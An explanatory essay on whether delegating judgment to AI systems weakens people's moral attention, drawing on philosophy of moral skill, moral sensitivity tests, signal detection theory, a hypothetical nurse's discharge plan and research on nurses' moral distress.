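# Does Delegating Judgment to AI Erode Users' Moral Attention?

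## What is moral attention, and how is it measured?

Moral attention means noticing the morally relevant features of a situation and giving them due weight. Philosophers have written about it since the 1940s, mostly as a matter of how one person sees another. Psychologists have tested parts of it since the 1980s, mostly in students and in professionals such as dentists, nurses and accountants. The subject is now relevant to AI because people let AI systems draft difficult letters, rank job applicants and summarise patients' histories. Delegation here means letting another person or a system make, prepare or frame a judgment one would otherwise have made. Whether people who delegate come to notice less is a question about change over time. Answering it requires a clear definition of noticing and a way to detect a decline in it.

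### An ordinary case

*Designing a Future Worth Wanting* (Gorichanaz, 2022) illustrates what the philosopher Shannon Vallor means by moral attention with a passer-by who sees a stranger studying a map and reads her face and posture to work out whether she needs help or is only planning her route. Suppose three people walk past such a woman. The first doesn't notice her. The second sees a tourist blocking the pavement. The third sees that she has turned the map round twice and keeps glancing at the darkening street, and it strikes him that she is lost and a little frightened. He may still walk on, and probably should if he is late for a hospital visit, because giving her need due weight doesn't mean putting it first. But only he is in a position to decide whether to help, because the other two haven't noticed that she might need it.

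The idea that attention is a moral matter comes from the French philosopher Simone Weil (1909–1943). She understood attention religiously, as emptying oneself and waiting for the truth of a thing to appear, with God as the final object. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch took over the idea, dropped the religion and made attention more active. She called it "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Her main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, is a mother-in-law, M, who thinks her son's wife, D, is rude and juvenile. M hides this and behaves well throughout, and Murdoch even supposes that D has moved away or died, so that nothing M does can affect her. Then M suspects herself of jealousy and snobbery, looks again, and comes to see D as spontaneous and youthful. Murdoch thinks something moral has happened even though M's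 conduct hasn't changed. On her account, the first way to fail is not to notice that the situation calls for effort, because "I can only choose within the world I can see." But she doesn't think noticing is enough. Julius King, a character in one of her novels, perceives other people's vanity very accurately but gives it the wrong weight and uses it to hurt them.

### Four ways to attend badly

Murdoch's idea of attention as a loving gaze is hard to test. The philosophers Schuster and Lazar (2024) offer an account that is easier to break into parts. Their paper, *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, is about recommender systems, the software that picks what an online platform shows each user. They assess attention along four dimensions: what one attends to, how much, in what way, and for what reasons.

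Schuster and Lazar give the example of a swimmer who comes across a small child struggling in shallow water. If he notices the child but keeps half his mind on his lap time, he attends to the right thing but not enough. If he gives the child his full attention but has to force himself, he attends enough but in the wrong way, because the sight should have held his attention without effort. If he watches closely only because he is the babysitter and fears a lawsuit, he attends for the wrong reasons. They add that anyone who saves the child does the right thing, so these are faults in the swimmer rather than in the rescue.

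Schuster and Lazar argue that inattention can be wrong even when it causes no harm. Their example is a babysitter who stares at a phone all evening while the child puts herself to bed. Nothing bad happens, but the babysitter was still negligent, solely because of where the babysitter's attention went. Schuster and Lazar accept that this may not convince readers who value attention only for its results, but those readers can still use the four dimensions. The dimensions are useful for thinking about AI because a tool can improve one without changing the others. For example, software that points a nurse to a patient's fear directs her attention to the right object, but how long she attends to it, and why, still depends on her.

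Schuster and Lazar also hold that attending well is a skill, in a fairly minimal sense: it has success conditions, people develop it through practice guided by those conditions, and the tools they use shape it. They compare it to the skill of a bicycle mechanic, who wants the bicycle to run fast, safely and comfortably, and who after years of practice sees worn gear teeth where a novice sees only metal parts. Similarly, adults have learned not to stare at a person in a wheelchair, as a child might, both from instruction ("don't stare") and from the pleased or irritated faces of people they looked at. Tools shape the skill too. For example, friends who live far apart get good at reading each other's moods from messages and have less use for physical cues.

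If this is right, moral attention could weaken without practice, which is the worry behind the term "moral deskilling". The comparison seems weakest on feedback. The mechanic can hear a badly set chain rub, but the passer-by who missed the lost woman never finds out. Schuster and Lazar think moral standards are generally clear enough to learn from, which is plausible among friends, who complain, but less so among strangers and clients. They also acknowledge that some philosophers treat moral skill much like any other skill, while others think it is extremely hard or even impossible to acquire.

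### Noticing comes before judging

Psychologists developed a similar idea by asking why people who reason well about ethics still act badly. In the 1980s, James Rest divided moral action into four components. The first, moral sensitivity, is seeing how one's actions affect others and what responses are possible. The others are moral judgment (working out which response is right), moral motivation (putting that response ahead of other things one wants) and moral character (carrying it through).

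*Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007), a review of how researchers measure the first component, opens with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank ruptured when another vehicle struck it from behind at more than 30 miles an hour. A recall coordinator at Ford reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for human life had woken him at night when he began the job but had faded into "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". Nothing in the story suggests that he had forgotten how to reason about right and wrong. It is one man's recollection, but it shows what a failure of the first component, with no machine involved, might look like from the inside.

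For a long time, most research focused on moral judgment, for which reliable tests existed, although judgment scores explain only about 10–15% of the variation in moral behaviour. Moral sensitivity and moral judgment overlap but are distinct. Jordan reports that in one dental school, sensitivity and judgment scores correlated at 0.51 among first-year students and at a statistically insignificant 0.24 among more advanced ones. The components are listed in order but don't necessarily happen one after another. Rest and his colleagues described loops running in both directions. A person who dreads the consequences of acting, for instance, may look less closely at the situation.

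The model is useful for sorting evidence about AI into findings about noticing, judging, and taking responsibility for what follows, the last of which belongs to Rest's later components. A person can lose one of these abilities and keep the others. If an experimenter describes a dilemma, shows people a chatbot's opinion and finds that their verdicts shift, the result is about judging. It provides little evidence about noticing, because the experimenter had already pointed out the dilemma.

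*Moral sensitivity* is the ability to recognise that a situation raises a moral issue. *Moral awareness* is the recognition itself, on a particular occasion. *Moral attentiveness*, a term from the management scholar Scott Reynolds, is a habit of looking for the moral side of daily life and thinking about it. A dentist may be good at recognising moral issues but rarely look for them. Even if she has both the ability and the habit, she may fail to notice on a rushed afternoon that her patient can't afford the crown. Many authors use *sensitivity* and *awareness* interchangeably. Jordan found three working definitions of sensitivity alone: recognition plus an emotional response, recognition by itself, and recognition plus a sense that the issue is important. Moral attention is closest to the last because it includes giving the issue "due weight".

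### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure moral sensitivity is to ask people about themselves. Nursing researchers mostly use the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, developed by Kim Lützén and colleagues. In its revised form, nurses rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Suazo, Pérez-Fuentes and colleagues (2020), in *Moral Sensitivity, Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, gave it to 330 Spanish nurses and quote one of the statements: "My ability to sense the patient's needs is always helpful in my work." A nurse who agrees is saying that her ability is useful, which presupposes that she has it. The nine items cover moral responsibility, moral strength (the courage to act for the patient) and moral burden (the strain that comes with sensing needs and conflicts of values), so a good part of the score is about taking responsibility and how heavy it feels. The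 responsibility items were also only weakly related to one another in this sample, with an internal consistency of 0.53, where researchers usually hope for 0.7 or more.

On Reynolds's attentiveness scale, people rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Auburn University's *Moral Attentiveness Self-Assessment* reproduces all twelve, including "In a typical day, I face several ethical dilemmas." A person's rating of that statement depends on both how many dilemmas her day contains and how many she notices. A manager who passes all her hard cases to an AI system could truthfully report fewer dilemmas while remaining just as good at noticing them.

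Self-report has a deeper problem that better wording would not fix. To report that they have stopped noticing something, people would have to notice it. The passer-by who missed the lost woman has no memory of missing her. If someone asks him that evening whether he is alert to people in need, he can only think back to the occasions he noticed. He could notice half as much as he used to and still get the same score. Self-report can still show what people value and how burdened they feel.

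Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues (2021), in *Moral sensitivity in business*, gave 196 German and Swiss employees both Reynolds's scale and a test built on short business cases. They expected people who scored high on one to score high on the other, but the correlations were close to zero: −0.02 for the part of Reynolds's scale about perceiving moral issues and 0.07 for the part about reflecting on them. A finding from one kind of instrument therefore can't stand in for a finding from the other. After each case, the employees rated the importance of eight considerations, four moral and four commercial, which the researchers had written out for them. The case test therefore measured how people weighed moral considerations more than whether they noticed them, and people inclined to present themselves favorably scored slightly higher on it. For these reasons, the results don't show that the cases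 measured noticing and the questionnaire didn't.

### Tests that bury the issue in a case

The alternative is to present a moral issue in a realistic situation, without labelling it, and see who notices it. The oldest well-tested instrument of this kind is the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, which Muriel Bebeau and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Dental students observe an exchange between a dentist and a patient, take over the dentist's role, and then answer questions about what they would recommend, what worries the patient, and why they would take that approach. Raters check the answers against the issues that experts found in the case, such as whether the patient understands his dental condition or can afford a treatment that may not help him much. Jordan reports that the raters agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87) and that students who took the test twice, about two weeks apart,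 got fairly similar scores (a correlation of 0.69). More advanced students did better than beginners.

The students knew, however, that the test was about professional ethics. Although the issues were hidden, someone who knows there is something to find searches harder than someone on an ordinary working day. Schmocker and colleagues kept the words "ethical" and "moral" out of their items for that reason. Rebecca Ann Lind and colleagues went further in a study that Jordan also reviews. They showed 111 television viewers a report on a hit-and-run accident, then interviewed them, supposedly about their opinions of TV news. The viewers mentioned about half of the story's ten general features, but on average only 3.6 of the eleven ethical issues in how the station had reported it. This result is probably closer to what people notice in everyday life than any result from the dental test.

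A test of moral attention needs cases in which the moral issue is present but not obvious, and these are hard to write. For *Measuring value sensitivity in medicine*, raters scored how strongly moral and strategic considerations figured in draft cases, and a case remained a candidate only if neither was too obvious. The form of the question matters as much. Naudé and Bornman (2026), in *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, analysed the answers of 120 final-year students of physiotherapy, audiology and related fields to twelve clinical cases. The students picked the relevant principles from a list of ten and described in their own words what worried them. On one case, 77% picked a correct principle but only 36% gave an adequate description. On another, the figures were 29% and 96%. So a student can pick a correct principle without seeing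 what is wrong, or the reverse. Descriptions are the better measure for a study of AI, because outside a test people have to notice moral problems without a list to choose from. Students also gave better descriptions of cases that experts had rated as morally more intense. That finding rests on only twelve cases, but it suggests that a study using different cases before and after a period of AI use could mistake a difference between the cases for a change in the users.

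### Missing an issue, or keeping quiet about it

Naudé and Bornman counted a student as correct if she picked at least one of the principles that the experts had listed, so a student who ticked all ten would have passed every time. Most tests of moral sensitivity share this flaw to some extent, because they count the issues people find but not the ones they imagine. This gives high scores to people who see ethical issues everywhere. It also makes a growing reluctance to speak up look like a loss of the ability to notice issues.

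Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers worked out in the 1950s for problems such as reading radar screens, separates these possibilities. Imagine a reviewer with a hundred case files. Fifty contain a real moral issue and fifty only look as if they might. Her hit rate, H, is the share of real issues that she flags. Her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless files that she flags. The theory supposes that every file makes an impression of some strength on her, that impressions from the two sorts of file follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that she flags any file whose impression exceeds a threshold. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Then:

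d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the curves and measures how well she tells real issues from false ones. The second, her criterion c, is zero when her threshold is midway between the curves and positive when she is reluctant to flag.

At the start she flags 80% of the real issues and 20% of the harmless files, which gives d′ = 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and c = 0. After a year of working alongside an AI system she flags 60% and 10%. Her hit rate has fallen by a quarter, but that overstates her loss of moral sensitivity, because most of the change is reluctance to report. Her d′ has fallen only to 1.53, while c has risen to 0.51. If only her threshold had moved, lowering her false alarms to 10%, she would still have caught about 66% of the real issues. So about 14 of the 20 lost points come from caution and about 6 from poorer discrimination.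 If she had flagged 60% of the real issues and still 20% of the harmless files, all 20 points would have come from poorer discrimination.

| Reviewer | Real issues flagged | Harmless files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, mostly more reluctant | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| Later, mostly worse at telling them apart | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

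A test without harmless cases gives the last two rows the same score. Few tests of moral sensitivity include such cases. Julia Karcher's test for auditors, which Jordan describes, removes the ethical problem from some versions, but each auditor reads only one case of that kind, far too few to estimate anyone's false-alarm rate. Even with fifty files of each sort, the standard error of each d′ in the example is about 0.3, so a drop from 1.68 to 1.53 could easily be chance.

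A rise in the criterion, c, can also have more than one explanation. The reviewer may still see the patient's fear but leave it for the system to deal with, which is a retreat from responsibility. Or she may now need a stronger cue before anything strikes her as a moral matter at all, which is much closer to a change in noticing. The effect on the patient is the same, but the remedies would differ, and a researcher would have to question the reviewer about the files she passed over to find out which explanation was right.

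Cohen's d, which is different from d′, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. Schmocker and colleagues found that employees in education, health and social work averaged 5.21 on their test, while employees in trade, industry and construction averaged 4.99. The standard deviation was about 0.83 in each group, so the difference of 0.22 gives a d of 0.27. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.27, a randomly chosen person from the first group would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58% of the time. The d′ of 1.68 can't be judged on this scale because it measures how well one reviewer sorts files, not a difference between groups. A study of AI might well use both measures, calculating each person's d′ and then the Cohen's d between people who had used the system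 and people who had not.

### With the system and without it

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a system that flags signs of distress in patients' messages. A nurse using the system may catch more than she used to catch alone. This is aided performance, and it doesn't show what she would catch at the bedside or when the system is down. A carry-over effect is a change in unaided performance that remains after the assistance is removed. A nurse could perform better than before with the system but worse than before without it. She could also improve in both conditions if the flags taught her what to look for.

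Showing a carry-over effect requires an unaided test, a period of use, a second unaided test, and a comparison group that did the same work without the system. Older studies of ethics teaching show why the comparison group is necessary. In one by Liisa Myyry and Klaus Helkama, which Jordan reviews, a handful of social psychology students who had taken no ethics course scored markedly lower on a second test of moral sensitivity. In another, by Henriikka Clarkeburn, the scores of many science students without ethics teaching rose or fell between tests. If those students had used a chatbot in the months between tests, researchers without a comparison group would have wrongly attributed the changes to it.

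## How could delegating judgment weaken moral attention?

Vallor argued in *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013) that people can lose moral skills through lack of practice, much as craft skills declined when factories began to mass-produce goods. This is the main reason to expect a harmful carry-over effect. But someone who works with an AI system might miss something morally important for less worrying reasons. For example, the system may have left it out of a summary, and the person's own ability to notice it could be unchanged. These explanations call for different remedies, and researchers could distinguish between them with a well-designed study.

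### Vallor's argument

Vallor's paper is about soldiers who hand decisions about force to automated weapons, but the argument is general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Virtues such as honesty and compassion are habits. People acquire them by repeatedly doing what the virtue requires, at first with guidance from someone who already has it.
2. Virtue depends on moral skill, which includes quickly seeing what a particular situation demands. Skill isn't enough for virtue, because a skilled person may fail to act or may act for bad reasons, but good intentions without skill fail too.
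3. People practise moral skills within particular activities, such as caring for a patient or deciding whether to fire.
4. Technology can take over those activities, or change them so that they no longer offer much practice or feedback.
5. People who have the skill may then lose it, and newcomers may never form it.

Vallor doesn't think that a human supervisor solves the problem. For example, an officer might approve or reject an automated system's requests to counter-attack a hostile computer network. To deserve the power to overrule the system, the officer needs expertise in such decisions, which people gain by making them and having others correct them. If the system makes them all, the officer can't gain that expertise. Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that the system might choose better than people do. She would still regret the loss of human expertise, as many people would regret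 a world in which nobody could make beautiful things by hand, even if machines made them well.

Vallor also writes that whether a technology causes deskilling is an empirical question that depends on how people use it, and she thinks technology can raise moral skill too. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield to soldiers, or give them feedback on how well their habits match military norms of restraint. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, Vallor (2015) calls such gains "upskilling" and describes the possibilities as rich but so far underrealised. According to *Rituals and Machines* (2019), an article on her work, she fears that care robots could deprive nurses of practice in conversation, touch and empathy, but she welcomes robots that take over only the most exhausting tasks, so that nurses can concentrate on caring.

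Step 4 seems the most open to doubt. A nurse who delegates her paperwork still meets frightened people all day, and presumably at home too, so she may get plenty of practice. Schuster and Lazar, who treat attention as a skill, accept that moral skills may be specific to the settings in which people learn them. If so, comforting her mother won't keep a nurse good at planning discharges, but getting worse at planning discharges won't make her worse at comforting her mother either.

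Schuster and Lazar extend Vallor's argument from systems that make decisions to systems that direct attention. They think relying on a recommender system could weaken a user's attention even if the system always picked the right things, because the user would no longer practise picking. Users may also become complacent, because people tend to give a task only as much attention as it demands. This is why drivers of partly automated cars tend to stop watching closely enough to catch the car's failures. Someone who thinks of a depressed friend only when her posts appear in a feed may forget her when they stop appearing. Schuster and Lazar acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and correlational. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that the literature on moral deskilling consists mainly of conceptual and narrative reviews, so the mechanisms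 that follow are hypotheses to test.

### One discharge plan

Suppose a hospital's AI system drafts discharge plans from patients' records, and a nurse checks and signs them. One patient, a woman of 84, is recovering from a broken hip. Her husband, who is about the same age, will look after her at home. The night staff noted in her record that he asked three times what to do if she falls, and that he has hardly slept for a week. He is frightened and exhausted. The nurse signs the plan without doing anything to help him. A year ago, when she wrote the plans herself, she would have sat down with him and perhaps arranged some help. At least five things could explain the change.

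One possibility is *lost practice*. Writing a plan used to make her ask who would be at home and how they were coping, and she did this dozens of times a month. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each act of delegation may be reasonable even though together they erode the skill. If this is what happened, she should miss the husband's fear even when the system is down and she has the full record and plenty of time. The deficit should grow over months, be larger in nurses who delegate more, and shrink after a nurse goes back to writing plans herself. A trainee who has used the system since her first day has no skill to lose, and her scores might even rise, but more slowly than those of trainees who write their own plans. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025), a review, calls this slower learning "upskilling inhibition". A study would need a comparison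 group to detect it.

A simpler explanation is *pre-selection*, in which the system's summary and draft never mentioned the husband's questions. Ulrich, Oh and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* when they ask what follows from letting an AI tool decide which of a family member's remarks were noteworthy. The effect should appear on the first day of use and vanish when the nurse reads the full record or talks to the husband. She should also notice the relatives the summaries mention and miss those they leave out. But hospitals are starting to use AI to record and write up conversations with patients. If the system left the husband's questions out of the record itself, reading the full record wouldn't help, and a researcher would have to go back to the original conversation.

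### When the task changes

Now suppose that the draft did mention the husband's fear, in its last paragraph, and that the nurse read it. Her task on the screen was to approve the document, so she checked the doses, the dates and the order for a walking frame, found no mistakes and signed. The husband's fear was not an error in the document, so it didn't stop her from signing. This is *reframing*, because her question has changed from whether two old people would cope at home to whether a document is correct. *Deskilling dilemma*, a medical article, similarly warns that clinicians may become preoccupied with interpreting AI output instead of dealing directly with patients.

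If reframing is responsible, giving the nurse the full record won't help much, but changing the question will. A researcher could test this by giving nurses the same plan, then asking some whether the couple can manage and others to check the plan for errors. The first group should mention the husband more often.

Reframing can also last. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) gives three conditions for the process named in the title. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. She encounters an explicit and usually simplified version of one of them, such as a score. That version, unmodified, then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. Nguyen's opening example is a couple who wore step-counting Fitbits on a long holiday with an old friend. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they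 hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

The hospital's system might show each nurse how many plans she has approved by noon and how many of her patients have returned within thirty days. Nguyen wouldn't count it as value capture if she used those figures as rough guides and occasionally asked whether they still served her patients. But she might judge her mornings by the numbers while still saying, when asked, that a good discharge is one where the family can cope. Nguyen calls this "application capture", because the metric now determines how she applies her values but hasn't changed how she describes them. He concentrates on metrics, so a draft without a score is a less clear case, though its headings ("medically stable", "transport arranged", "carer at home") could become a working definition of a good discharge.

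Value capture mainly affects how much weight the nurse gives to what she notices. She might describe the husband's state accurately if asked, yet leave it out when she says whether the discharge went well. She would also keep using the new standard on a ward without the software. A researcher who tested her there might mistake this for lost practice, unless they asked her separately what she had noticed and how much it mattered.

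### Leaving it to the system

The nurse may also have seen the husband's fear and felt sorry for him, but assumed that the system, or whoever set it up, had allowed for it. This would be a case of *shifted responsibility*. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) cites work by Cai and Mattingly suggesting that people who delegate judgment to a machine can feel less responsible even when it only advises them. The paper also uses Elish's phrase "moral crumple zones" for arrangements in which the user of an automated system ends up bearing the responsibility. A nurse could therefore feel less responsible for the husband even though the hospital, which has her signature, holds her fully responsible.

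If this explains her behaviour, she should readily mention the husband when a colleague asks an hour later what she noticed. She should also start acting on what she sees once she is personally accountable for it, for instance because she must telephone each family the day after discharge. In signal detection theory, her criterion, c, would have risen while her d′ stayed the same, whereas lost practice would lower d′. This difference may not last, because someone who believes that relatives are the system's job has little reason to keep looking at them and could eventually stop noticing them.

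### An answer before she looks

Finally, the draft may have caused *early closure*. The nurse reads that the patient is fit to go home before she has formed her own view, so she skims the record for support and stops when she finds it. The effect should shrink if she writes down her own judgment before seeing the draft. But judging first also requires her to read the record herself, which would remove pre-selection too. To test for early closure alone, the researcher should give every nurse the full record and vary only whether the draft comes before or after her judgment.

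Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar experiment in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image, and others saw them only after recording provisional answers. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. Seeing the AI's answers early had very little effect on their answers about critical or life-threatening findings. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found that AI advice influenced their assessments more under time pressure, which is common on a hospital ward.

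Judging first has a drawback too. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who did so rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion in such cases. They may have settled on their own answers too early. These experiments also test judging more than noticing, because the radiologists' screen listed all 33 findings, whereas the nurse has no list that includes whether the husband is frightened.

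### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Can it start on the first day? | What should restore her concern for the husband? | Does it remain without the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost practice | No | Months of writing plans herself | Yes |
| Pre-selection | Yes | Reading the full record or meeting him | No |
| Reframing | Yes | Asking her whether the couple can cope | Only if value capture has set in |
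| Shifted responsibility | Yes | Making her personally answerable | Probably not at first |
| Early closure | Yes | Judging before she sees the draft | No |

An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't detect lost practice. So if researchers find that nurses miss more while using an AI system, that doesn't yet support Vallor, because any of the other explanations would produce the same result. Pre-selection can also lead to lost practice. If the summaries never mention relatives, the nurse gets no practice in thinking about them, and after some months, giving her the full record may no longer be enough to make her consider them.

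### Old skills and new ones

Vallor took the word "deskilling" from the sociology of work, where its history complicates her argument. She cites Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) on how automated machine tools devalued machinists' skills. But she acknowledges that scholars have used the idea less in recent decades, largely because computers seemed to create as much skilled work as they destroyed. For example, many office workers who had filed and copied all day moved on to more demanding tasks.

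Similarly, if the system saves the nurse on the ward half an hour of typing and she spends that time with the husband, she will probably learn more about his fear than she did when she wrote the plans herself. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a version of this argument, that people who lose technical skills might gain skill in judgment and virtue instead, provided that they work at it and reflect on how their capacities may be declining. The paper adds that this could go wrong if a system always takes over the same narrow task, because people then never practise that task, however much else they do.

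When machinists lost skills, the people who gained them were mostly engineers and office workers. There are reasons to doubt that a similar shift would make up for a loss of moral skills. An economy may only need someone to have the skills, but the husband needs the person in front of him to notice that he is frightened. Vallor considers whether software engineers could hold the moral skills that soldiers lose, but says it is unclear how they would practise them. Textbooks aren't enough, and she doubts that simulators carry the moral weight of real cases.

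Earlier office computers took over filing and left most of the judgment to people. When a machine takes over the judgment, it is less clear what more demanding work is left for people. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, Vallor (2017) warns that machine expertise, or something that passes for it, will look like an attractive substitute for human expertise. Automation has eventually opened new fields for human expertise in the past, but she thinks present conditions may well disrupt that pattern.

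In *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, Ferdman (2025) distinguishes the loss of skills such as basket weaving, which may be harmless, from the loss of core human capacities such as thinking, caring and forming relationships. But Ferdman accepts that handing over some planning does no harm if it lets people exercise the same capacities in other activities. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what people do with the time they save, which researchers can observe. Nurses who use the system still have occasions for practice if they spend more time with families than before, but they may well lose them if the hospital gives them more patients instead.

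### Who decides which skills survive?

Nurses rarely decide how to spend a saved half-hour. Ferdman argues that it is unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" who resist deskilling by willpower. People learn a capacity from mentors and communities that value it, and their surroundings invite some activities and discourage others. Ferdman would probably call a ward a "capacity-hostile" environment if the software offers a finished plan, managers count signatures and no senior nurse asks about relatives. *Rituals and Machines* adds that treating deskilling as a personal choice risks blaming people for choices they are not really free to make, and that designers have less power to reshape working life than critics sometimes assume.

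Reflecting on one's own decline is a weak safeguard, since people don't remember what they failed to notice. Even someone who notices the decline can do little alone. *From data to meaning*, an article on nursing judgment, describes Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. Resigning can preserve a judge's own standards, but the guidelines still apply to the next judge.

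If institutions matter more than willpower, moral attention among nurses who use the same software should vary more between wards than within them. That would fit Vallor's argument, since she calls on military leaders, educators and designers to preserve opportunities for practice. But then a study of one hospital would be weak evidence of the software's effects elsewhere.

Institutions can preserve practice on purpose. The ethicist Brian Patrick Green gives the example of airlines, which he says could automate every part of a flight but reserve the autopilot for the uneventful parts, so that pilots keep the skills they need for take-off and landing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that organisations accept minor inefficiencies and deliberately give people some tasks that would otherwise go to machines. Institutions should avoid systems that routinely take over where judgment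 matters most, which is the example *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on crisis-management technology, uses to illustrate moral deskilling. A hospital could let its system draft the routine plans and have nurses write the plans of patients who will depend on a frail or frightened relative. But if the system identifies those patients, the nurses lose practice at recognising them.

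## What does moral distress among nurses and doctors tell us about noticing?

The nurse who signed the discharge plan may have felt calm about it. If she had noticed the husband's fear but had no time to help him, she would probably have gone home upset. Such distress is therefore a clue to what nurses notice. Researchers have measured it in thousands of nurses but have rarely tested noticing itself.

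### Knowing what to do and being unable to do it

The philosopher Andrew Jameton named moral distress in a 1984 nursing ethics textbook. As Giannetta, Villa and colleagues (2022) recount in *Moral Distress Scores of Nurses Working in Intensive Care Units for Adults*, he distinguished it from moral uncertainty and moral dilemmas. A nurse is morally uncertain when she senses that something is wrong but can't say which values are at stake, or even what the problem is. She faces a dilemma when she sees two defensible courses of action and can't take both. She suffers moral distress when she is sure what she ought to do but the institution she works for makes it nearly impossible.

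*Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, by Epstein and Delgado, illustrates the difference between a moral dilemma and moral distress with two nursing-home residents. Mr Anderson is 92, has had Alzheimer's disease for over ten years and can no longer swallow properly. His children want him to have a feeding tube. The staff think it would only upset him, because he always pulls the tube out. Both views are defensible, so this is a dilemma. Mr Jones is 82, has dementia, and has kicked and punched three staff members, who ended up in the emergency room. His nurses are sure that he needs some sedation. But his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, don't grasp how bad things are. The nurses have to keep going into his room, and they are morally distressed.

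According to Nathaniel, a nursing researcher, a nurse in moral distress is aware of a moral problem, accepts some responsibility for it and judges what would be right. Then, because of real or perceived constraints, she takes part in something she believes is wrong. So a nurse in moral distress has noticed a moral problem. A calm nurse may have noticed nothing, but she may also work on a ward where she can do what she thinks is right. Or she may disagree with her colleagues, for instance because she thinks Mrs Jones is right to refuse sedation. Epstein and Delgado warn against calling the undistressed nurses on such a ward insensitive.

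Some researchers now define moral distress more loosely. According to *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, it requires only a morally challenging event, psychological distress, and a direct causal link between them, so a nurse who doesn't know what to do can also qualify. This makes distress slightly weaker evidence of noticing, since she may feel upset before she can say why. But unease may be how some nurses notice. Nishiumi (2025), in *Psychiatric nurses with high moral sensitivity responding to ethical issues*, interviewed nine such nurses, who described feeling discomfort when someone treated a patient without respect, and then realising that the issue was ethical. Nine nurses with high moral sensitivity can't show how common this is. If it is common, anything that soothes nurses could also make them less likely to notice ethical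 issues.

### What the questionnaires count

Most research on moral distress uses versions of a scale that the nursing researcher Mary Corley developed. Nurses read a list of situations and rate how often each one distresses them and how much. In the intensive care studies that Giannetta and colleagues reviewed, the most frequent source of distress was carrying out unnecessary tests. Resuscitating patients merely to prolong life and giving families false hope were among the most intense sources. Because the list names the problems, it can't be used to tell whether a nurse would have noticed them unprompted.

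A version for psychiatric nurses gives an item the same score, zero, whether the nurse has never been in the situation or has been in it and felt no distress. A zero could therefore reflect a well-run ward or a nurse who no longer minds. Comparing wards or countries is also difficult. Salari, Shohaimi and colleagues (2022), in *The severity of moral distress in nurses*, gathered 56 studies and had to sort them into five incompatible scoring ranges. Even within each range, more than 95% of the variation in results reflected differences between the studies rather than chance.

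Moral sensitivity scores aren't much easier to interpret. *The level of moral sensitivity among nurses* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 99 studies of 29,387 nurses who had filled in versions of the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire. On a common 7-point scale, the average was 4.49, which the paper calls moderate. The average was 5.22 in China, 4.82 in Korea, 4.44 in Iran and 3.28 in Turkey. But among the Turkish studies that used the same 30-item version, averages ran from 2.56 to 6.13. Differences in how researchers gave or scored the questionnaire seem a likelier explanation for that range than differences in nurses' attention within one country. All 99 studies relied on self-report and surveyed nurses at a single point in time, so they can't show whether anyone's sensitivity had risen or fallen.

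### Do sensitive nurses suffer more?

If moral distress depends on noticing ethical problems, nurses who notice more of them should be more distressed. Ohnishi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of moral sensitivity on moral distress among psychiatric nurses*, tested this with 918 nurses in Japan and 522 in Finland, reasoning that nurses "unaware of existing ethical problems must feel little distress". In both countries, more morally sensitive nurses reported more distress, with a coefficient of 0.21. The two countries differ greatly in culture and staffing, so the link probably isn't specific to either.

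The link between scores on the two questionnaires may be partly an artefact, though. The sensitivity questionnaire was unreliable, especially its items on moral responsibility, which Ohnishi and colleagues dropped. The remaining items covered moral strength and moral burden. Since the burden items are about strain, some nurses may have reported the same strain on both questionnaires.

Zhao and colleagues take the opposite view, that greater sensitivity relieves distress, and they cite training programmes that seem to have worked this way. The two views may be compatible. A nurse who notices more has more to be upset about, but she may also notice problems sooner, while she can still do something about them. A course that teaches nurses to recognise ethical problems probably also teaches them how to raise them with a doctor, and this alone could reduce their distress.

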